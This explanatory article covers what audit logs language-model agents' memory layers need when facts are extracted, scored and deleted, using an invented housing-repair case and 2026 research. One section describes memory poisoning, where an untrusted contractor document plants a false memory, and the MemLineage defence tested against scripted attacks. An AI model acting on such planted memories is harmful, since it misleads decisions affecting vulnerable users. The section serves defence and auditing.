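# Audit trails for language-model agents' memory: what to log when facts are extracted, scored and deleted

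## How an agent's memory works and what an audit trail is for

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. A language-model agent connects a model to software tools, so it can also look up an account, send a letter or book a repair. The model alone carries nothing over from one session to the next, because conversation does not change its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the prompt is gone when the session ends. Developers who want an agent to recognise a returning customer therefore add a memory layer, which is software outside the model that stores, searches and changes what the agent remembers between sessions.

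An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records that an organisation keeps so that someone other than its own engineers can later check what a system did and why. Agents with long-term memory particularly need one, because they may act today on a sentence that a model wrote about a person months ago and that perhaps nobody has read since. Research so far has mostly focused on making memory useful. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works by the memory operations they touch. Retrieval came up in 269 and writing in 200, but forgetting came up in only 66 and audit, meaning the reconstruction of which records justified an action, in 88. The paper presents the collection as a map of the field, not a complete census.

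### The memory cycle

Products differ in detail, but *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a loop that long-term memory layers share. The loop starts when a message arrives. Before writing anything new, the memory layer compares embeddings to find what it already holds on the subject. An embedding is a list of numbers (384 in the paper's experiments) that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The layer computes the new message's embedding and fetches the stored memories with the nearest embeddings. A search for "no power in the kitchen" can find "the circuit is dead", although the two share no important word.

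A language model then receives the new message, the memories just found and a short window of recent conversation. It may extract a fact ("Alice moved to Lyon"), revise an older fact or summarise the session. The memory layer stores the new text, computes an embedding for it and adds it to the search index. Cloudflare's Agent Memory service follows the same pattern, but also has the model sort each extracted item into a type (fact, event, instruction or task) and then checks for duplicates.

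Nothing more happens until the user makes another request. The application then searches the store again and places some of the results in the prompt, and the model answers or calls a tool. The search returns only some of the memories, and the application selects from those. Mem0, which makes a widely used open-source memory layer, describes this second step: "Your app decides which returned memories to include in the prompt." A memory can therefore be stored and returned by the search but never reach the model. If it does reach the model, it may also affect the next memory, because the model that writes new memories sees the old ones. The layer may later replace a memory with a newer version, let it expire or delete it.

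Some systems update memory in the background, outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now does this, drawing on many past chats and revising the result over time to keep it current. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The wording a user sees today may therefore differ from the wording at the time of an earlier decision, and it can change without a message from the user.

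### Source records and derived memories

The cycle produces two kinds of material. A source record is an input the agent received and stored, such as a user's message, a document or the result of a tool call. A derived memory is anything the agent wrote from other records, such as an extracted fact, a summary or an embedding. A derived memory's lineage is the set of recorded links back to the records it came from. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code. A week later it writes a profile entry from the summary, so the code is now stored in four places, including Alice's original message.

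The share of a store that consists of derived memories depends on whether the raw messages are counted. The same researchers replayed 128 sessions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long two-person conversations, in their main run. After each session they gave a small open model the three most similar earlier memories and asked it for a summary and up to eight facts. The model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversational turns. The turns outnumber the memories by almost three to one, so the model writes most of the store only if one counts just the part that the agent searches. In Mem0 that part consists of derived memories, and the raw messages are kept in a second database. An agent that later "remembers" something therefore normally retrieves the model's wording rather than the user's.

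A derived memory also usually depends on more than one message. If everything in the model's prompt counts as a possible influence, the memories in this run had about 25 direct parents each and, through earlier summaries, traced back to an average of 167 turns.

Users seldom ask for memories to be saved. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had obtained their own data under European law and donated it. In 84 cases, the memory followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that"; the system had saved the other 96 per cent unprompted. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, 95 per cent, among 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies concern ChatGPT's older saved memories. Both also identified requests by trigger words,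 so they would have missed requests in unusual wording, but there would have to be a great many of those to overturn the result.

Dash and colleagues judged 84 per cent of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said; the connection was looser in the rest. They also found health information in the stored memories of 35 per cent of their participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to remember such things unless asked. Zaman and Hoque add that a passing complaint can be stored as a lasting trait, as when questions about a cough become "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They support this with selected examples, which show that it happens, but nobody yet knows how often. They rate about 3.6 per cent of both the conversations and the memories as high or extreme risk, so their counts do not show that memory concentrates the worst risks.

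### An invented case: Mara and the repair agent

In this invented example, Mara's landlord is a housing association that lets tenants report faults to a repair agent, which puts each report in a queue.

On 3 March Mara tells the agent that she uses an oxygen concentrator at home. This machine supplies her with oxygen and runs on mains power, so a power fault is urgent for her. She also mentions that she works nights. The agent stores both facts and writes a profile summary, which the association uses only for drafting letters. Her message is a source record, and the two facts, the summary and their embeddings are derived memories.

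On 10 June Mara reports a dead electrical circuit, and the agent puts her in the ordinary five-day queue. On 1 July she contests that decision because she explained in March why a power fault could not wait. On 15 July she asks the association to erase her health data under the right to erasure in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

Any of several failures would have put her in that queue. The search on 10 June may not have returned the fact about the oxygen concentrator, because "dead circuit" and "oxygen" are not obviously close in meaning. The search may have returned the fact, but the application left it out of the prompt. The fact may have been in the prompt but had no effect on the model's output. Or a person or a background process may have altered the fact between March and June. Mara waits five days in every case, but each failure is in a different component and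 needs a different repair.

### What sets an audit trail apart from other records

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record (one in which later changes can be detected) that links technical events to the people who approved them. In one of their scenarios, a bank customer follows an assistant's mortgage advice and then learns from the underwriters that the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were live at the time and who had authorised them, and in many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. Their event types cover the model from training to deployment and monitoring. They do not cover what an agent does while it runs, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues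 (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents*, and Mara's case was decided by what the agent did while running.

A debugging log would be of little use to her. Engineers use these logs to find faults in software, so they record error messages, failed calls and the values of variables. As far as anyone knows, no error occurred on 10 June. The search ran, the model replied and the report went into a queue. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, a 2026 paper on securing agents that operate tools, distinguishes ordinary debugging logs from records that let an investigator determine what an agent saw, how it reached its decision and on what authority it acted.

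A performance trace, which is a timed record of the steps in a run, comes closer. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), it typically covers every model call, tool call and memory read or write, plus totals for token use, error rates and delays. That review lists compliance auditing among the uses of traces, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) argues in *NovaFabric* that a trace in an ordinary database cannot serve as audit evidence because an administrator can alter or delete it without detection. In June 2026 he read the official documentation of eleven tracing tools and found none that offers cryptographic protection against this. He was arguing for his own system and did not test the tools, but a broader survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found little reporting of tamper-evident traces.

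Whether a good trace is enough depends on who will rely on the record. It may be enough for an internal review, where the engineers trust their own database. But Mara is disputing the housing association's conduct, and the association administers the database, so she has no reason to accept a record that it could have edited after 1 July.

The memory store itself shows what it holds when someone opens it on 1 July, which may differ from what it held three weeks earlier. Some stores keep old versions. Ameur and colleagues found that Mem0 2.2.1 has a history table, and that deleting a memory writes its old text into that table. But a list of past versions does not identify the decisions in which the agent used them, and copying a memory's text during deletion creates a separate problem, because the text remains in the history table.

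### Three questions for the trail to answer

Mara's complaint and her erasure request together raise the three questions a memory audit trail has to answer: why the agent believed something, why that belief did or did not affect a decision, and whether a removed item is gone.

Here, "believed" means that the store held a record the agent would treat as true if it came up. To explain such a belief, an auditor has to trace the stored sentence back to the message of 3 March and know what else was in the model's prompt when it wrote the sentence. Asking the model to cite its sources does not fully solve this. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that those citations may capture only part of the history that supports a memory, so a sound memory can look unfounded. If the memory layer records no origin at all, an auditor can inspect only the memory's wording.

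The link from belief to decision is harder to establish, partly because influence differs from justification. Wang and colleagues observe that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. Mara's complaint also concerns something that apparently had no effect, which is hard to prove. If the log contains no record of a memory search on 10 June, either no search took place or the search wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

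They also prove that some logs can never show whether an agent followed a rule, however many events they record. Suppose a machine-checkable rule requires the agent to send a power fault to the urgent queue whenever its prompt contains a medical need for electricity. Checking the log could show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log cannot decide. If no record that bears on the rule has a field for the memories in the prompt, the outcome is always the third. Even with that field, the log can establish which text the model received but not how the model weighed it, because the weighing happened inside the model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili, for one, places that weighing outside what his records can reconstruct.

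A deleted item may survive in copies made before the deletion. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in conversations, and the small model copied 14 of them exactly into derived memories. Deleting the original messages would have left those 14 in plain text. For Mara, the places to check include her message, the fact about the oxygen concentrator, the profile summary, the embeddings of all three and any backups.

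An audit log that quotes the fact to explain the decision of 10 June is one more copy of her health data, and if the log resists alteration, the association cannot easily remove that copy. Ding and colleagues found this conflict unresolved in the literature they surveyed: an append-only ledger lets people check past records, but its permanence makes a genuine request to forget hard to honour.

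## Recording fact extraction

Extraction is the step where a model reads new material and writes down facts for the memory layer to keep. Mem0's published design, for example, separates proposing a fact from deciding what to do with it, while its current software does both in one model call. An audit trail has to work with either design.

### Mem0's old and new designs

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a pipeline with two steps. The first starts when a new pair of messages arrives, usually the user's message and the assistant's reply. The model receives that pair, a summary of the whole conversation and (in the paper's experiments) the ten preceding messages, and it returns a list of candidate facts. For each candidate, the memory layer then fetches the ten stored memories with the most similar embeddings and asks the model to choose an operation:

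- ADD stores the candidate as a new memory.
- UPDATE replaces a stored memory with a fuller version.
- DELETE removes a stored memory that the candidate contradicts.
- NONE (NOOP in the paper) changes nothing, because the fact is already there or is irrelevant.

UPDATE and DELETE can leave a store that is hard to explain afterwards. In Mem0's *custom update memory prompt*, which contains the instructions for the second step, the stored "I really like cheese pizza" and the new "Loves chicken pizza" become "Loves cheese and chicken pizza", a sentence the user never said. In another example, the stored memory is "Loves cheese pizza" and the new one is "Dislikes cheese pizza". The model deletes the old memory without storing the new one, and the paper's pseudocode does the same. An auditor who opened that store would find no sign that the user had ever expressed an opinion on cheese pizza.

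Mem0 replaced this design in April 2026. According to Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide, a model now reads the conversation alongside ten related memories and lists the new facts in a single call. The memory layer then removes exact duplicates by comparing hashes (short, fixed-length fingerprints that change if the data change) and inserts the rest. When information changes, the memory layer keeps the old fact and adds the new one, so the search has to rank the current one higher. Mem0 reports that its score on the LoCoMo benchmark rose from 71.4 to 91.6 and that extraction takes about half as long.

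The change helps an auditor because extraction no longer overwrites or deletes older wording. But it also removes the record of what the model decided to do with each fact. Mem0 had recommended the older prompt to customers who wanted "traceable decisions (ADD, UPDATE, DELETE, NONE) for auditing or compliance". Now the model is given the related memories and omits facts it classes as already known, so an auditor can't tell from the output whether a missing fact was left out for that reason or overlooked.

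### Event types and their fields

Five event types are enough to describe both designs.

| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source received | Source id; time; who or what sent it, and by which channel; hash of the content | What did the agent receive, and from whom? |
| Fact proposed | Source id and text span for each fact; model and prompt version; everything shown to the model; raw output; whether the call succeeded | What did the model write, and what was in its prompt? |
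| Fact rejected | The proposed fact; the check or model that rejected it; the reason; id of any stored memory that it duplicated or contradicted | Why is this fact missing from the store? |
| Fact accepted | The proposed fact; checks applied, with results; resulting memory id; the database's confirmation | Which proposal produced this memory, and when? |
| Fact merged | The proposed fact; id of the existing memory; wording before and after; model and prompt version; resulting memory id | Which part of this memory came from which source? |

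The memory layer should write one "fact proposed" record per model call, even if the call yields no facts. It should then write a separate record for each proposed fact, showing whether it was rejected, accepted or merged. A NONE outcome counts as a rejection with the reason "already stored" or "irrelevant".

A text span marks the start and end of the passage that supports a fact, so a reviewer can find the evidence quickly. But the model usually chooses the span, and its citations can be incomplete. The log must therefore also include the instructions, recent messages, stored memories and conversation summary in the model's prompt. Mem0's published design refreshes that summary in the background. Unless the memory layer keeps each version, nobody can reconstruct the prompt later, even if every message was saved.

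Source material can also be lost. The memory tool claude-mem used to hold the raw inputs and outputs of tool calls in a queue and delete them after summarising them. Nobody could then recover the raw data, so the developers later added a separate table to store it.

The sender field has become more important since Mem0's redesign, which gave facts stated by the agent the same weight as those stated by the user. Mem0 could now store "the electrician has fixed the circuit" even if only the agent said so. Since version 2.0.8, its searches have also returned an attribution field with each memory.

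The log needs the status of each call and the database's confirmation, as two corrections in Mem0's changelog show. Before version 2.0.11, a failed extraction could return an empty list, as if the conversation had contained nothing worth keeping. Before version 2.2.1, the software could report a successful ADD for a record that the database had rejected. A log based on those reports would have included memories that were never stored. The log also needs separate times for receipt and storage, because Mem0's hosted service processes additions asynchronously. It first returns an event ID, which the application can use to check the outcome later.

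### The records for Mara's two facts

Suppose Mara's message of 3 March reads: "I use an oxygen concentrator at home, so a power fault can't wait. I also work nights." The housing association's memory layer would write four records.

| Time | Event type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Source received | Source msg-301; sender: Mara, signed in to the tenant portal; content hash 9f3c… |
| 14:02:14 | Fact proposed | Call ext-88; extraction model 4.1, prompt version 7; shown: the version 7 instructions, msg-299 to msg-301, no conversation summary, no stored memories; raw output: (a) "Mara uses an oxygen concentrator at home", msg-301, characters 1–66; (b) "Mara works nights", msg-301, characters 68–86; call succeeded |
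| 14:02:15 | Fact accepted | ext-88 (a); duplicate check: none found; stored as mem-41; database confirmed |
| 14:02:15 | Fact accepted | ext-88 (b); duplicate check: none found; stored as mem-42; database confirmed |

The profile summary gets its own proposal and acceptance records, which list both facts among the material shown to the model.

With these records, an auditor on 1 July can establish that the agent has held the fact about the concentrator since 3 March and that it came from Mara's own message. The auditor can also compare the fact with its text span and see that the stored sentence omits Mara's statement that a power fault couldn't wait, which the store alone would not reveal. The omission could be seen as fair compression, since most people would realise that the machine needs electricity. But it may also have hurt her in June, because a search for "dead circuit" has less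 to match in a sentence that doesn't mention power. The log provides evidence for either view, but a person still has to judge it.

### Which errors the fields expose

*TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors a model makes when writing memory into three classes. An omission leaves out key information from the input. A corruption changes, contradicts or misattributes a fact that the input or the earlier memory supports. A hallucination adds a substantive fact that neither supports.

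Their examples show which fields a reviewer would need. One system was given a text saying that a church's mosaics had not survived and that an abbot later left a description. It stored a memory in which the abbot described the mosaics as lively. A reviewer needs only the text span and the stored sentence to spot that corruption. Another system was given a list of labelled sample commands, such as "add new email to contacts", and stored them as things the user had done on 10 January 2024. A reviewer needs the full prompt to call this a hallucination, because the date or the action might have come from an earlier memory. If it did, the error would be in the record of that memory.

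The researchers trained a small open model to avoid such errors. For each input, the model generated eight sets of memory edits, and a second model scored each set for coverage of the input, preservation of existing memory and faithfulness to the evidence. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the highest-scoring set to the lowest-scoring one, provided the gap was large enough. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the results on 463 held-out cases. It marked major omissions in 8.08 per cent of memory updates, corruptions in 0.14 per cent and hallucinations in 0.01 per cent. These rates were 40.1, 79.1 and 50.0 per cent lower than those of the best competing system for each type of error, though the hallucination rate fell from only about 0.02 per cent. The training score covered much the same qualities as the judge's assessment, so the comparison somewhat favours the new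 system.

The judge received the earlier memory, the new input, the edits and the updated memory. An audit log should let a reviewer recover all four, because nobody outside the organisation can repeat the assessment without them.

Omission was the most common class of error and the easiest to miss. On HaluMem, a benchmark for errors in agent memory, TRUSTMEM recovered 56.73 per cent of the facts it should have extracted and Mem0 recovered 42.91 per cent, so even the better system missed more than four facts in ten. Their F1 scores, which combine completeness with accuracy, were 69.45 and 57.31. These results do not contradict the 8.08 per cent, because HaluMem counts individual facts, while the judge counted whole updates, and only major errors, on different data.

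AtomMem, a third system in the comparison, had the highest extraction accuracy (87.50 per cent) but recovered only 0.28 per cent of the facts. An auditor who checked only each system's stored memories against their sources would have rated AtomMem the best of the group.

To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the source and look for what is missing. Suppose the store held nothing about Mara's concentrator. With the records described above, the auditor could tell four causes apart:

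- There is a "source received" record but no "fact proposed" record, so the message apparently never reached the extraction model.
- The "fact proposed" record is marked as failed, so the fault was technical.
- The call succeeded, but its output is empty or contains only "Mara works nights", so the model left the concentrator out.
- The model proposed the fact, and a rejection record gives the reason it went no further.

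If the memory layer logs only successful additions, all four cases look the same. If it also logs the source but not the empty result, an auditor still can't tell whether the model found nothing or never ran.

### Checking whether a change was justified

The error classes describe what went wrong with a fact, but a reviewer also has to decide whether the memory layer chose the right operation. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for judging that choice. Adding a fact is fully justified if it will be useful later, follows from the evidence visible at the time and is not already in an active memory. An update must use new evidence to change the right memory and keep any valid content that the evidence does not contradict. A deletion is justified if the memory is wrong, unsupported, duplicated or obsolete and the agent no longer needs it for the task. Making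 no change is right when the current state requires none.

Most of these conditions correspond to fields in the log, though no field can show whether a fact will be useful later. For an addition, the reviewer needs the text span and the stored memories available for comparison. For an update, the reviewer needs the wording before and after to see whether the merge dropped a valid detail. For a deletion, the reviewer needs the target and a stated reason, and the paper's delete command must include both. The examples in Mem0's older prompt include the target but no reason, so a reviewer would have to infer the reason from the new facts in the same call.

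Sun and colleagues used the conditions to train VerMem, a system that manages both its long-term memory and the text currently in its prompt. During training, one copy of a large model scored each memory operation and another assessed the completed task. VerMem averaged 48.01 and 59.85 across five benchmarks with two base models, against 41.96 and 54.31 for AgeMem, the strongest outside competitor. Without the scoring models' feedback, the same system averaged 41.76 and 53.64, slightly below AgeMem, so its lead depends on that feedback.

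These benchmarks measure success at tasks such as answering questions or following instructions, and the researchers cleared the memory after every task, so the results don't show how well VerMem would manage facts over several months. After training, VerMem runs without the scoring models, so it produces no verdicts to log. An operator who wanted verdicts would have to run the checks separately and add the results to the "checks applied" field.

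### Rejected facts and "no change" outcomes

Logging only changes to the store would hide several kinds of failure. For example, a memory layer might have a filter that blocks health information unless the user asks the agent to remember it. The filter could reject the fact about Mara's concentrator as intended. Without a record of the rejection, she would probably conclude that the model had missed her message, when the cause was the association's policy.

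A "no change" decision can also be wrong. Suppose the memory store already contained "Mara has asthma", and the model decided that the fact about the concentrator added nothing new. A reviewer could spot the false match only if the log included the id of the asthma memory. Even a correct "no change" has some value as evidence that the tenant told the agent the same thing twice. Sun and colleagues' VerMem records each rejected command with the reason it failed, and its training records include decisions to do nothing.

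Most organisations can afford to store complete prompts, despite the repetition. In Mem0's published design, a message appears in one prompt as part of the new pair of messages and in about five later prompts as a recent message, so the log would contain about six copies. Conversations in LoCoMo average 26,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At about four characters per token, six copies of a conversation take up roughly 0.6 megabytes, not counting the summaries, instructions and retrieved memories.

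Privacy is the stronger objection. If a filter keeps Mara's health information out of the store but the rejection record quotes it, the log holds the information the filter was meant to exclude. The record can instead give the source id, the text span and the reason for rejection, so a reviewer can read the original message while it still exists. The raw output needs similar care because it also contains the rejected wording. Likewise, the log can list the id and version of each item in the prompt, with a hash of the whole prompt. This avoids most of the copying, but it works only while the memory layer keeps those versions, because the hash can confirm that a surviving copy is the right one but can't be used to rebuild the text.

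### When an untrusted document plants a false memory

In a variation on Mara's case, a contractor uploads a site report that wrongly states that nobody in her building uses medical equipment. The agent summarises the report and later writes in Mara's profile that she has no medical equipment at home. If the log records only who wrote each memory, it lists the agent as the source of this false statement, just as it does for mem-41.

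*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) examines an attack in which someone places suggestive material in a web page or document and waits for the agent to turn it into a memory. Many systems could protect their memories with digital signatures, which are values computed with a secret key that let others verify who wrote something. In this attack, however, the signature is valid because the agent did write the memory.

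MemLineage signs the history of each memory along with its content. Each entry records its writer, a hash of the original source and a hash of the prompt from which the model wrote it. It also lists its parents, which are the earlier entries in that prompt, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly each one influenced the new text. These links form a graph that can be followed from any memory back to its sources.

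Each entry also has a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external. The system computes the level of a derived memory *c* from its parents *p*:

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with weight *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

Higher levels are less safe, and a memory takes the level of its riskiest parent if that parent's weight exceeds the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the contractor's report is external, at level 3. If the report influenced the summary with a weight of 0.8, and the summary influenced the profile entry with a weight of 0.6, then the summary and the entry are also at level 3. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the system checks these levels and can refuse to act.

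Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage against three scripted attacks, all of which succeeded when there was no defence. Signatures alone stopped an outsider from writing directly to the store under an unregistered key, but they failed against the two attacks in which the agent itself signed the harmful memory. MemLineage stopped all three. These tests used no live model, so they show that the mechanism works when the weights are right. Ouyang and Hou also tested a live model on six banking tasks, where only one attack succeeded without any defence. When they deliberately made the agent vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

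The weights are the least reliable part of this method. The simplest approach gives every item in the prompt a weight of 1, which misses nothing but marks many harmless memories as untrusted. A second model can estimate the weights instead, but the influence it detects may fade as the agent rewrites its own memories. In one of the paper's simulations, the weight starts at 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.7 at each further step, so it falls to about 0.22 by the fifth step. With a threshold of 0.3, the memory then loses its untrusted label and the system treats it as fully trusted, because an entry with no parent above the threshold gets level 0 by default. The paper recommends a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of that length. It also notes that operators can reverse the default, but this causes more false alarms.

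An audit log should record the parents, the weights, the threshold and the resulting label. An auditor can then recompute the label under a stricter rule, or ignore the weights and follow every link. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for groups of agents that share a memory, likewise keeps the path from a summary back to a poisoned source after blocking an action, so that people can investigate.

In the variation on Mara's case, that path would lead from the profile entry through the summary to the contractor's report, with no message from Mara along the way. The auditor would know that the agent had relied on the contractor's claim, and could compare it with what Mara wrote on 3 March. The path alone would not prove the statement false, since the contractor could be right and Mara mistaken.

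## Recording scores

After a memory layer accepts a fact, it still has to determine how long to keep it and when to show it to the model. Many systems use numbers for this, and developers tend to call them all scores, although there are at least four different kinds.

| Score | What it estimates | When the memory layer computes it | Usually stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Whether a memory is worth keeping and recalling | When it writes the memory; in some systems again after use | Yes |
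| Confidence | Whether the memory is true | Starting value at writing; in some systems a reduced value at each reading | Only the starting value |
| Relevance | How well the memory matches one query | At each search | No |
| Sensitivity | How private the content is | At writing, and again if the user's preferences change | Yes, where it exists |

A fact can score high on importance and low on confidence, or the reverse. The contractor's false claim that Mara has no medical equipment should score high on importance, because so much depends on it, but low on confidence. A log field that contains only "score: 0.9" is therefore nearly useless, because it doesn't show which of the two was scored.

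### Importance, recency and relevance

The usual way of combining scores comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village whose inhabitants are language-model agents. To choose memories for an agent's prompt, the software adds three numbers:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The researchers set all three weights, the α values, to 1. The software multiplies recency by 0.995 for every hour of game time since it last retrieved the memory, so recency halves in just under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the software creates the memory. The prompt defines 1 as "purely mundane" and 10 as "extremely poignant". Cleaning a room gets 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and the query's, which measures how closely the two lists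 of numbers point in the same direction.

Because the three numbers have different ranges, the software rescales each of them across the memories before adding them:

scaled *x* = (*x* − lowest *x*) / (highest *x* − lowest *x*)

Rescaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. A memory's total therefore depends on the other memories scored with it, and adding one memory can change the totals of all the others.

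According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, but the details vary. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts it for coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2.0 for importance and 3.0 for relevance. Its prompt has the model rate how useful a memory will be for a software task rather than how poignant it is. In Mesa-LLM, a simulation library, the rating prompt also includes up to five recent memories (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*), so the same sentence can get a different importance rating depending on what came before it. Auditors therefore need the prompt that produced a rating in order to interpret it.

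Ratings can also be missing. *UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates people testing websites, computes importance only in its slower background loop and ignores importance for any memory that has no rating yet. Mesa-LLM's code silently replaces a missing rating with 1, the lowest grade, so an auditor who finds a 1 can't tell whether a model judged the memory unimportant or nobody rated it.

### Confidence that fades with age

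Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes software for running a long-lived agent in which confidence in a fact halves at regular intervals:

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *c*₀ is the starting confidence, *t* is the fact's age and *h* is the half-life, 30 days by default. Suppose the housing association used this formula and stored the fact about Mara's concentrator with a confidence of 0.95. By 10 June the fact is 99 days old, and its confidence has fallen to 0.95 × 2^(−99/30), or about 0.10. The software calculates the reduced confidence only when it reads the fact.

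The drop could do harm because, when two Springdrift facts share a key, a periodic clean-up keeps the one with the higher confidence. If the clean-up compares the reduced values, it would keep a new claim from the contractor over Mara's own statement, even if that claim started with a confidence of 0.20.

In her case, a fact's age is also a poor guide to whether it is still true. Someone who needs an oxygen concentrator in March probably still needs it in June, whereas "the lift is out of order" may be false by the evening. Giving each kind of fact its own half-life would help, though somebody would have to choose the values. Brady's evidence can't show whether 30 days is a good default, because it comes from one operator who ran one agent for 23 days, less than a single half-life. Brady offers it as an illustration, not as proof of general effectiveness.

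Springdrift's design is easy to audit, however, because its logs are append-only. An auditor can trace a fact to its creation and recompute its confidence for any later date, provided the log also records the half-life in force at the time.

### Importance that rises with use

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, let importance depend on how useful a memory turns out to be. After each answer, the software estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed. The estimate, τ, is the share of the memory's words that also appear in the answer. The software then raises the memory's importance:

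new importance = min(1, old importance + 0.30 · τ · *d*), where *d* = 1 / (rank + 1)

If ranks start at 1, a top-ranked memory with half its words in the answer gains 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The software skips the update if the model gave the words in its answer an average probability below 0.80, because an answer the model was unsure of is weak evidence that the memory helped.

MEMOIR never lowers a fact's importance score. Anand and colleagues tested a version that lowered scores with age, and its search found 5.92 percentage points less of the evidence for multi-hop questions, which can only be answered by combining facts from several places. Lowering the scores made it harder to find facts like the one about Mara's concentrator, which go unused for many sessions before they are needed to answer a question.

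A rule that rewards only retrieved memories would keep favouring the same ones, so MEMOIR adds a bonus for memories that the search has rarely returned:

bonus = 0.05 · √(log(1 + *t*) / (1 + *n*))

In this formula, *t* is the number of queries so far and *n* is the number of times the search has returned the memory. With natural logarithms, the bonus after 1,000 queries is 0.13 for a memory the search has never returned and 0.04 for one it has returned ten times.

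Anand and colleagues measured the effect on 1,905 questions about ten LoCoMo conversations. Without these updates, the top five results contained 58.82 per cent of the evidence needed. The updates and the bonus together raised that share by 1.50 points overall and by 7.17 points on multi-hop questions. The updates alone raised it by only 0.42 points overall, which could be chance. Ten conversations are a small sample. The method also can't help with the first question to a new store, because it has nothing to learn from yet.

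Word overlap is also a crude measure of how much a fact contributed to a reply. Suppose the agent had put Mara's report in the urgent queue because of the fact about her concentrator, and had replied, "I've marked this repair as urgent." The reply shares no word with "Mara uses an oxygen concentrator at home", so τ would be zero and the fact would get no credit for the decision in which it mattered most.

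A fact's importance changes with use, so the log needs to record each change and the answer that prompted it. It also needs to include the exact scoring formula, which is easy to lose. The MEMOIR paper gives the weight of its penalty for repetitive results as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another, and reports that the researchers did not keep the final version of the experiment's code.

### Sensitivity

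Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, presents MaRS, a memory design that gives every memory a sensitivity between 0 and 1. The software estimates it from patterns such as phone numbers and from classifiers for topics such as health, and users can raise or lower it. When the store outgrows its token budget, the software can rank memories for removal by a retention score:

retention score = (utility − λ · sensitivity) / token cost

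Utility combines factors such as age, frequency of use and similarity to the agent's current goal, and λ sets how heavily privacy counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and each of Mara's facts takes up 10 tokens. The concentrator has a utility of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90, so it scores (0.80 − 0.45) / 10 = 0.035. Her night work has a utility of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 0.20, so it scores (0.50 − 0.10) / 10 = 0.040. The software would delete the concentrator first, although it is the more useful fact. An organisation might defend that on privacy grounds, but a tenant who relies on the machine would probably disagree. To see that privacy determined the order, an auditor needs the utility and sensitivity logged as separate values.

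For each insertion, access, summary and removal, MaRS logs the policy and its settings, the score, the values used to compute it and a short written explanation. The record holds a hash of the content instead of the text. Even so, anyone who sees a sensitivity of 0.90 beside a tenant's name can tell that the organisation held something private about her.

Alqithami's experiments don't show that sensitivity scores protect privacy. They consisted of 300 simulations covering six forgetting policies and five memory budgets. In the abstract, a hybrid policy has the best overall score, about 0.911, but in the results table it scores 0.589 and random deletion ranks first with 0.635. Alqithami explains that random deletion takes little computation, which raises its overall score, and that the test of social recall counts only the references an agent chooses to make. On privacy, the five policies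 in the table scored between 0.722 and 0.780, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.485). The table compares whole policies, so it can't isolate the effect of the sensitivity penalty.

### Event types and their fields

These systems need five event types between them.

| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score assigned | Memory id and version; kind of score; value and scale; model and prompt version, or rule; everything shown to the model; whether the value is a default | What produced this rating, and from what information? |
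| Score changed | Memory id; kind of score; value before and after; what triggered the change; inputs to the calculation | Why does the value differ from the original? |
| Ranking computed | Search id and time; query; embedding model version; formula version; every candidate with its component values and total; number of places | Why did the search return these memories and not others? |
| Threshold applied | Search or clean-up id; the threshold; each memory it excluded, with the value compared | Which memories never reached the ranking? |
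| Formula or weights changed | Version; full formula, including weights, half-life and any rescaling; time it took effect; who approved it | Which rules applied on a given date? |

Gradual fading needs no "score changed" records, because an auditor can recompute it from the memory's age and the formula.

Logging every candidate often takes little storage, because many searches first collect a limited pool of likely matches and rank only those. With 50 candidates at about 60 bytes each, a ranking record is roughly 3 kilobytes. Memories outside the pool have no total score to log, so the record should also state how the search chose the pool.

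### Mara's ranking on 10 June

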